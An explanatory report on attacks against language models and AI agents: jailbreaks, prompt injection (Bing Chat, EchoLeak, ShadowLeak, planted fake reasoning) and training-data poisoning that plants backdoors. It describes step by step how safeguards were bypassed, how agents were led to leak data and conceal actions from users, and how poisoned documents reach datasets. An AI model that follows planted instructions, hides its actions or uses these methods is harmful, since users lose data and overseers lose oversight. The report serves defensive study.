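# Prompt injection, data poisoning and the security of AI agents: the contest between attackers and defenders

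## What the attacks are and how security is judged

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and companies increasingly connect them to mailboxes, files, web browsers and payment systems so that they can act as well as write. Attackers can turn such a system against its users or makers by wording a request cleverly, planting text where the system will read it, or tampering with the data it learns from. These attacks are studied in adversarial machine learning, a field that grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024, and says the field has a history of publishing defences that stronger attacks then break.

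### One stream of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The software around the model appends that token and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. All of the model's input arrives in this one sequence. When a customer types a question into a bank's chatbot, the bank's software puts its own instructions first (the system prompt), adds the customer's question and perhaps some passages from the bank's documents, and sends it all to the model as a single sequence.

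*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions; it only predicts the next token. SQL injection is an older flaw in websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command, which lets visitors get the database to run commands of their own. Programmers can prevent it by sending the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets it as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent, so the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt more weight than a retrieved document, but this training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the document.

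An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending email, running code or making payments. It works in a loop. If a user asks it to arrange a meeting, the model writes a request for the user's calendar in a fixed format. Ordinary software recognises the format, fetches the calendar and adds it to the model's input. The model then continues from the longer text, perhaps by requesting that an invitation be sent. Many agents also save notes and reload them in later sessions. An agent takes in far more text written by strangers than a plain chatbot does, and a bad output can lead directly to a harmful action.

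The model's behaviour comes from training, which usually has several stages. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from the web, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. They then train it on smaller sets of example answers and human judgements, which teach it, among other things, to refuse certain requests. These later stages curb unwanted abilities but do not necessarily remove them, and NIST points out that an attacker can try to restore them.

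### Where the attacker stands

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a request to get a model to do what its developer forbids. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse to write threatening messages, and a man who wants to frighten a former partner asks for one as dialogue in a play. If the chatbot complies, the person harmed is the former partner, who took no part in the conversation. NIST traces many hand-written jailbreaks to two weaknesses. Some jailbreaks, such as role-play, exploit the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form that the model can process but that its safety training did not cover, such as a less common language. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards for most forbidden requests in a field.

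In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in what a model reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. For example, a job applicant might add a sentence to a CV, in white type on a white page, asking for a glowing assessment. A recruiter who asks an assistant to rank the applications does not see the sentence, but the model reads it along with everything else. The victims are the recruiter, who used the tool as intended, and the other applicants. An attack on an agent can do more harm. In his series *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, as saying that attackers may try to bias a web-browsing agent's opinion while it shops or, more seriously, make it fetch and leak private data such as emails or login credentials.

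Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone plants material in the data a model learns from to change its later behaviour. For example, an attacker who gets enough doctored examples into a coding assistant's training data may teach it to suggest code with a security hole. This harms the programmer who accepts the suggestion and everyone who uses the finished software, perhaps months later. Poisoning is possible because developers need more text than anyone can inspect. Some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so the model may look normal until then.

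These terms are not used consistently. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST calls certain attacks by users "direct prompt injection" and the third-party kind "indirect". Reserving "prompt injection" for attacks that involve a third party is useful because the remedies differ. A company can close the account of a customer who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but closing the account affected by a prompt injection would punish the victim. An attacker can also combine these methods by poisoning training data to plant a trigger phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it.

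### Stating what a defence must withstand

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines threat models by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes computational effort. For example, someone attacking an email assistant might want copies of password-reset messages, know which product the victim uses, and be able to send the victim up to a thousand messages but not see the assistant's replies.

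Carlini and colleagues treat this statement as part of the defence, because without it nobody can test the defence fairly. An attacker with no limits could alter the model's stored numbers, and every defence would fail. A defender who never states the limits can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. The limits also apply to critics, so an attack that exceeds them does not refute the defender's claim, though it may show something valuable about real-world use.

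What an attacker can do depends largely on what they have access to. Jailbreaks require only the ability to send requests to the model. Prompt injection requires control over some document, web page or message that the model will read, and data poisoning requires control over part of the training data. NIST also lists control of the model itself as a form of access. Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, so an attacker can train away its refusals and doesn't need prompts that get around them.

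Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model's workings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines white-box access as access in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how small changes to the input would shift the output, so the attacker can use it to choose which changes to make. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Sometimes the outputs include the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens, which the attacker can use to judge whether an attempt came close, and sometimes they are only the finished text. Grey-box access falls between white-box and black-box. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* also lists a "no-box" level, at which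 the attacker has neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it.

Black-box attacks are more practical against a commercial service because they use the same interface as any customer. Defenders still learn more from white-box tests, since a defence that survives an attacker with full access will also survive one with less, but a defence that survives limited access may not survive full access. Secrecy also gives a closed model only partial protection, because attackers can develop an attack on an open-weight model and then use it on the closed one.

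### Kerckhoffs's principle

An attacker with limited access to a model may still know how the defence around it works. Security engineers apply a rule here that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second of his six requirements for a military cipher was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without trouble. By secrecy he meant that of the tables, code books and machines, not the key. Equipment shared among many people may be compromised in any engagement that one of them fights in, even if nobody commits treachery, whereas the holders of a key can change it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) extends it to security of any kind, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure,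 so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

For AI systems, this means that a defence must hold even when the attacker knows its design. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random quantity added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Confidential instructions are also a poor basis for a defence, because users have repeatedly got models to reveal their system prompts. Secrecy may still slow an attacker down, but it is a mistake to count that delay as strength.

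Nasr and colleagues extend the principle to resources and assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. They accept that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it is beyond current technology. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not qualify. This is a demanding standard, and a company that protects something of modest value might reasonably settle for making attacks expensive, as long as it claims no more than that.

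Knowledge of the design matters because it lets the attacker adapt. A static attack comes from a fixed list, written without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is tailored to that defence. The attacker tries a version, observes how the defended system responds, keeps what helped and tries again. A program or a patient person can do this. Static lists are easy to use and make results easy to compare, but they consist of texts that worked on some earlier model, and a defender may have built the defence with those texts in mind. A defence needs to pass such a test, but Carlini and colleagues consider a pass very limited evidence of security. They see red-teaming as the more rigorous test, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent and try as hard as they can to make it fail.

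### Average and worst-case performance

Testers usually report an attack success rate, which means little unless they say what it is a percentage of. The rate per attempt estimates the chance that a single try succeeds, and the rate per test case is the share of goals that an attacker reaches after repeated tries. Suppose a test has 100 cases, each with a different forbidden goal, and the attacker makes ten attempts at each. If 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per test case is 50% if those successes fall in 50 different cases, but only 5% if they all fall in the same five.

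Ordinary testing measures how well a system performs on average. A tester samples some hundreds or thousands of typical inputs and takes the mean, so rare failures hardly affect the result. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing even one failure. That might be good enough for everyday use, but security has to account for such rare failures because an attacker deliberately searches for an input that fails and can then use it again and again.

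In symbols, let $x$ be an ordinary input, $y$ the right answer, $f$ the model, and $L$ a penalty that grows as the output gets worse. Ordinary testing estimates the average of $L(f(x), y)$. For attacks that alter an input slightly, Carlini and colleagues define worst-case loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right],$$

where $x'$ ranges over every altered version of $x$ that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, as measured by $D$. The average over ordinary inputs remains, but for each of them the attacker gets to pick the most damaging alteration. A limit on distance suits images, where a small change leaves the picture looking the same. It suits planted text less well, since whoever controls a web page can write anything on it. The maximum then has to range over every text that the threat model lets the attacker place, and nobody can try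 them all.

Testing a system with attacks can therefore set an upper bound on its robustness, but not a lower bound. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) frames the question for language models as whether any input leads to an undesirable output. One successful attack proves that such an input exists, but a failed search does not prove that none does. A lower bound requires certified robustness, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's output. Cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, but NIST observes that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, whose defences are mostly trusted because they have worked so far.

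Willison says that in application security, 99% is a failing grade. This standard makes sense where an attacker can keep trying until something works and one success does lasting damage. It is too strict for some other uses. A shop whose chatbot occasionally grants an undeserved discount can treat the loss as a cost of business, so an average is the right measure there.

### Dual-use capabilities

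Some of a model's capabilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both protective and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is one example, because the same analysis helps a maintainer repair a flaw and an intruder exploit it. NIST suggests that defenders adopt AI tools for finding flaws so that their systems can withstand people who misuse AI for the same work. Removing this capability from a model, or having the model refuse every request on the subject, would deny it to maintainers as well as intruders. A developer who wants to keep the protective use therefore has to rely on safeguards that distinguish it from the harmful one, and a jailbreak is an attempt to defeat those safeguards.

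The contest between attackers and defenders raises three questions. Why do defences so often fail after their designers have reported success? Is this failure unavoidable because of how language models work, or could better engineering and harder testing prevent it? And if some attacks will always succeed, what should developers and governments do about capabilities that could let a single successful attack cause serious harm?

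## How prompt injection takes over an AI agent

For example, a user might have an AI agent that can search her notes, open her files and send email. She asks it to find Bob's address in the notes from last week's meeting and send him the project budget. Several people can edit those notes, and an outsider among them has added an instruction to send documents for Bob to a different address, which belongs to the outsider. The agent has no defences, so its software carries out whatever action the model writes.

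### From the request to the wrong recipient

The model's input begins with the system prompt, which lists the agent's tools, followed by the user's request. The model writes a call to the search tool, and the software runs the search. The outsider has had no influence so far, because every word in the input came from the developer, the user or the model.

The software then adds the notes to the input, which now contains the user's request, the list of attendees, budget decisions, Bob's real address and the outsider's sentence. The software may put markers around the notes to label them as tool output, but the markers are tokens like the rest of the input. The model has learned from examples to treat text between the markers differently, and it may fail to do so when a sentence is unlike those examples.

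To send the budget, the model must write a call to the email tool that includes a recipient's address. Its input contains both the address beside Bob's name, which fits the user's request, and the outsider's address, which the planted sentence says to use. The outsider has an advantage because his sentence is about the very choice the model has to make and reads like a correction to older information. People do put real corrections in meeting notes, and an agent that ignored them would be a poor assistant. If the outsider's address is the more likely continuation, the model writes it into the call.

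The software checks that the call has the right format, then sends the email. Nothing looks wrong, because the user did ask the agent to email this file. The email tool returns a confirmation, and the model writes a message to the user that it has sent Bob the budget. She sees only that message unless she opens the record of the agent's actions and checks the address.

The outsider could also have overwritten Bob's address. The agent would then follow the user's instructions and still send the file to the wrong person. Training a model to ignore instructions in notes does not protect it from false information in them. Software outside the model could check who supplied the address before the agent sends anything, but this agent has no such software.

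### Why parameterised queries have no equivalent

A real boundary between a programmer's commands and a visitor's text prevents SQL injection. In the classic example, given in Willison's (2022) *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a website asks for a name and the visitor types a quotation mark that ends the name early, followed by a command to delete the whole table. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which has a placeholder for the name and keeps the visitor's text separate. The database works out the command's structure from the programmer's text alone, so it can only compare the visitor's text with stored names, whatever that text contains.

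The remedy works for databases because they process commands and values differently, but a language model processes every token in the same way. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes all the embeddings through the same layers of calculation, where earlier tokens influence how the model represents later ones. No step fixes the command first and then treats the notes only as values. The notes also have to influence the output, or the agent could never find Bob's address in them. A boundary would have to let the address through and block the sentence next to it, even though both affect the output through their meaning.

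Willison wanted a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already did, and that instructions planted in its data input still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought this separation, which he called "parameterized prompts", was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing design of language models. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling the two apart. Putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message did not separate them. Rewording the prompts and retraining the models also failed to produce a model that separated them reliably and remained useful.

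The markers around a tool's output give little protection. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that this is because models identify the source of a text by its style more than by its label. They built probes, which estimate from a model's internal numbers whom it treats as the speaker. Planted text that imitated a trusted speaker produced internal states like those for the real one. In one attack, the researchers wrote text in the style of a model's own reasoning and inserted it into user prompts and tool outputs. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against leading models that had almost never failed without it. Before the model had produced any tokens, the degree of confusion that the probes measured predicted whether an attack would succeed.

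This finding complicates the NCSC's account, in which a model makes no distinction between instructions and data. Models do seem to represent who is speaking, but an attacker can fake the cues they rely on. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a cue that is harder to fake. In an ordinary model, a word has the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE applies a mathematical rotation to the embeddings of data, so data and instructions already differ before the first layer. Developers can add it to an existing model without repeating the initial training, and it improved separation even without special safety training. It is weaker than a parameterised query because the model must still learn to respect the difference, and a false address in the data would get through anyway. Still, the results suggest that the lack of a boundary between instructions and data is partly a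 design choice.

David C, the technical director who wrote the NCSC's comparison with SQL injection, prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. This is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. The agent in the example could send any file it can open to any address.

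### From translation tricks to planted web pages

The first well-known examples were harmless. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted several in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, and the text told the model to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside's instructions warned that the text might contain a trick. The next day, Willison named the attack "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. By 16 September, when he wrote *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he had gone from amused to concerned, because he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection.

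That same week, a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. People quickly got it to reveal its instructions and to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied two such attacks: goal hijacking, which replaces the program's task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which extracts the program's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough to carry out both.

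In these cases the attacker typed the text into the program himself. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could also reach someone else's assistant by planting text where the assistant would read it. They called this indirect prompt injection. They built test agents on OpenAI's models that, much like the agent looking for Bob, could search the web, read and send email, and consult an address book. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding text in web pages that it read while the user viewed them. Bing Chat ended conversations when users typed known jailbreaks, but it followed similar text when it came from a page.

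In one test, the planted text told Bing Chat to obtain the user's real name without raising suspicion, but left it to work out how. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked about his plans for the next day and then about his work, and when he said that he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his own name. It later offered him a link with his name encoded in it. The attack was less effective against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Text planted in a software package could change its suggestions, but had much less effect inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues showed that the attack was possible but did not report how often it succeeded.

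### The turn to social engineering

An attacker often wants a model to follow planted text without people noticing it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes web pages on which attackers hide the text by shrinking it to a single pixel, making it almost transparent, or placing it in comments and metadata that browsers do not display. Attackers also have to word the text so that a model will follow it, and this wording has changed as models have improved.

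Early on, an attacker could add a direct command for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that newer models are less vulnerable to this, and that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up information or access. It cites an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, with a list of routine tasks. Further down, it claimed that the recipient's AI assistant had full authority to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance" system.

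In testing, the email worked in 50% of attempts with one request, in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on the process for new employees. That request suited the attack unusually well because it sent the agent looking for the subject the attacker had written about, so the 50% rate is weak evidence of how often the same email would succeed with other users. OpenAI also reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

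Such an email is hard to filter because no single sentence in it is suspicious. Many companies have compliance systems, and some authorise assistants to use them. To check the claim, a model or filter would need facts about this company that it probably does not have. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The false address in Bob's notes is hard to detect for the same reason.

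Attackers also still use cruder methods than polite emails. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The most successful strategy was planting fake reasoning, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. This fits Ye and colleagues' account of how models mistake one speaker for another. Another approach presented the whole conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and small variations on it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The ranking of strategies doesn't reveal much, because the next two came within 0.3 percentage points of the first and participants chose freely what to try. Still, attackers who imitate the system around a model seem to do at least as well as those who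 imitate a colleague.

### Concealment

A prompt injection does more damage if the victim never finds out. Dziemian and colleagues use the term "concealment" for cases where the agent carries out the attacker's action and its final reply gives the user no sign of it. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains planted instructions. The agent follows them, marking a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leaving it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

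Most agents keep a record of their actions, but few people read one that is hundreds of lines long. The agent's final reply is a poor substitute because the same model writes it from the same input, including the planted text. An attacker can instruct the model to leave things out of the reply. Sometimes this is unnecessary because the reply already looks normal, as when the agent says it has sent Bob the budget.

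The competition measured how often agents both took a harmful action and concealed it. A program checked for the action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged the final reply against criteria that always included concealment. About 16% of attempts got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the action, and its reply passed in roughly half of those cases, for an overall attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 took the action far less often, and its reply passed in only about 24% of those cases, for an overall rate of 0.5%. A manipulated agent's reply therefore often reveals something is wrong, and a careful reader would catch some attacks.

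The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because more skilled participants, or the same ones with more time to refine their best attempts, might have done better.

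### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal a company's internal data by emailing one of its employees. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The attack had to cross several boundaries, and none of them stopped it.

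Microsoft used a classifier to catch prompt injections in incoming text. The researchers got past it by writing their email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient. Copilot didn't keep outside mail apart from internal documents, so when the employee later asked about something sensitive, its search could place the email in the same input as the company's own files. Following the planted text, the model included in its answer a web address on the attacker's server that contained the most sensitive details it had found.

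Microsoft had anticipated leaks through links and used a filter to remove links from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which the chat window would load automatically. A browser rule blocked images from sites Microsoft had not approved, but the approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser requested the image through Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server at an address containing the stolen details.

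The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. The attack worked only if she asked Copilot a question that brought the email into its search results, but she did not have to open the email or click on anything.

Only the first part of this chain depended on a language model. The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary web controls. If either had worked, it would have stopped the automatic leak even though the prompt injection had succeeded. Reddy and Gujral also criticize the decision to put outsiders' text in the same input as internal files. The attack needed private data, text from a stranger and a way to send information out, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta".

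Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a commercial AI system. However, researchers carried out the theft as a demonstration, and Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers.

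A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and then visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have seen no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

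### Images, screens and other agents

Attackers can also plant instructions in images. A model that accepts images converts them into numbers and processes these together with the text, so writing inside a picture can influence its output. A filter that scans only text would miss such writing. Greshake and colleagues built an early example and pointed out that instructions in images would be harder to detect.

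The problem is greater for computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard, because everything on the screen becomes part of the input, including advertisements and strangers' comments. In the competition, participants placed their attacks in sidebars, adverts and similar spots, and 3.13% of attempts succeeded, compared with 4.82% for agents that called tools through text and 2.51% for coding agents. Results varied widely between models. Computer-use attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. For both models, this was nearly twice the rate with text-based tools, so a model's resistance to planted text does not reliably predict how it will handle a screen.

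An agent's output can also become another agent's input. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a test agent that could read email, look up contacts and send messages. A planted instruction made the agent forward that instruction to the people in the user's address book, and any similar agent that read the message could do the same. The researchers noted that applications sharing a memory could also infect one another, and showed that an agent could copy planted text into its saved notes and follow it again in a later session.

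How far such a message spreads depends on how many agents it reaches and how often it works. If each manipulated agent forwards it to $n$ others, and it manipulates each of those with probability $p$, the average number of new victims per agent is $np$. The outbreak can grow when this number exceeds one. A message that works on only 2% of the agents that read it could therefore keep spreading if each victim forwarded it to a hundred others, since this would produce two new victims on average. In practice it would spread more slowly, because many contacts have no such agent and others have already received the message. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing email would slow it further, if people read what they approve.

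## How poisoned data plants hidden behaviour

A prompt injection affects an agent only while the planted text is in its input. For a longer effect, an attacker can plant material in the data a model learns from, or in a store that an agent consults repeatedly. There are five such places, and they differ in who can write to them and how long the damage lasts.

### Five places to plant data

Attackers can poison pretraining data, the mostly web text on which developers first train a model. Anyone who can publish a page or leave a comment can try to add to it, but they cannot know whether a developer will collect the text. What the model learns stays in its parameters and carries over to every product built on that model, unless later training removes it.

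Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers. These can come from the developer's staff and contractors, publishers of free datasets, and customers who upload their own examples to adapt a model. Developers also collect human feedback by asking people which of two answers is better, and train the model towards the preferred answers. Sometimes they do this through a reward model, which is a separate model that learns to predict people's choices. Someone who supplies false comparisons can therefore make harmful answers more likely. The effects of fine-tuning and feedback also stay in the parameters, and there is less training afterwards that could erase them.

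Retrieval stores and saved memory lie outside the model. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that software searches when a user asks a question, adding the best matches to the model's input. If the store includes a company wiki, employees who edit the wiki can change what the store contains, and outsiders can too if it includes support tickets or web pages. A poisoned document affects answers until someone removes it. An agent's saved memory holds notes that the agent writes, so anyone whose text the agent reads may get a false note into it. The note lasts until someone deletes it or the software discards it.

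### How a backdoor forms

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters so that the model predicts the training text a little better. False statements about a common subject compete with all the accurate text on it. A backdoor avoids this competition because its trigger is rare. Suppose an attacker plants documents in which an odd string of characters comes before gibberish. Hardly any clean document contains the string, so the clean data almost never contradicts the association. By learning to produce gibberish after the string, the model can predict the poisoned documents better without getting worse at its other predictions. The model passes ordinary tests because they do not contain the string.

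Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from another model's unrelated output if both started as copies of the same model. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered ordinary questions in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

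The researchers offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In outline, let $a$ be the contribution of the number task to answering in German, and $b$ the contribution of the name Michael. The poisoned lists always combine the task with the name, so they require only that $a + b = 1$. The task could therefore account for all the German ($a = 1$, $b = 0$), in which case the language model would not use German when Michael asks for a story. The clean lists have the task without the name or the German, so they require $a = 0$. This leaves $b = 1$, which makes the name a trigger.

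The effect also appeared when no other model had written the training data. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one that is no longer in use. These examples alone had little effect. After they added 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 71.9% of its answers to Michael.

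### The near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the attacks they tried needed about the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set was. Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. If an attack did need a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to plant more.

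The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. They trained each combination of model size and text amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, which made 72 models in all.

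The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system useless. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is high for improbable text, such as gibberish. If the trigger raised it by more than 50, the text was noticeably broken. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

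The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion, so the poisoned shares were

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, yet the attack worked about equally well and took effect at a similar point in training. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset any dilution.

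Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs enough separate updates to learn the association.

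Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came after them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, the number of poisoned examples was again the most important factor.

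Teaching a model to produce gibberish is simple and does limited harm. The pretraining experiments did not test whether 250 documents could teach an agent to leak files, or whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the largest model they tested was much smaller than frontier models. At the same ratio of text to parameters, a model with 500 billion parameters would train on 10 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as many as the largest model in the study. The number of documents needed may stay constant over that range too, but nobody has shown that it does.

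### Getting text into public datasets

The researchers in these experiments put the poison into the training data themselves, but an outsider has to get a developer to collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do this. The first, which NIST warns of, is to buy domains on a dataset's list of web addresses, in this case after their owners let them lapse. An attacker could have spent $60 on such domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images.

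The researchers bought several lapsed domains, served no images from them, and in six months counted over 800 downloads of the ten datasets, all of which an attacker could have poisoned. In a local test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of a dataset, and got the resulting model to misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had used the attack and found none.

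The second way exploits Wikipedia. Datasets use periodic snapshots of it, and the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before the software copied it, leaving volunteers too little time to correct the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles, but acknowledged that account blocks and limits on the rate of editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

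Wikipedia makes up only a small part of most training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether comments on ordinary websites could carry poison into the rest. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%. They did not post anything on live sites, but replaced comments in saved copies of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the replacements, and 5.5% of those got through the filters of an open dataset. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

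$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these would have no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than that.

Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 documents from Souly's experiments, but their poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. A backdoor might therefore need many more comments than documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the planted claims, so a campaign to spread a false belief may be more practical than one to plant the backdoor that Souly studied.

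### Whether later training removes a backdoor

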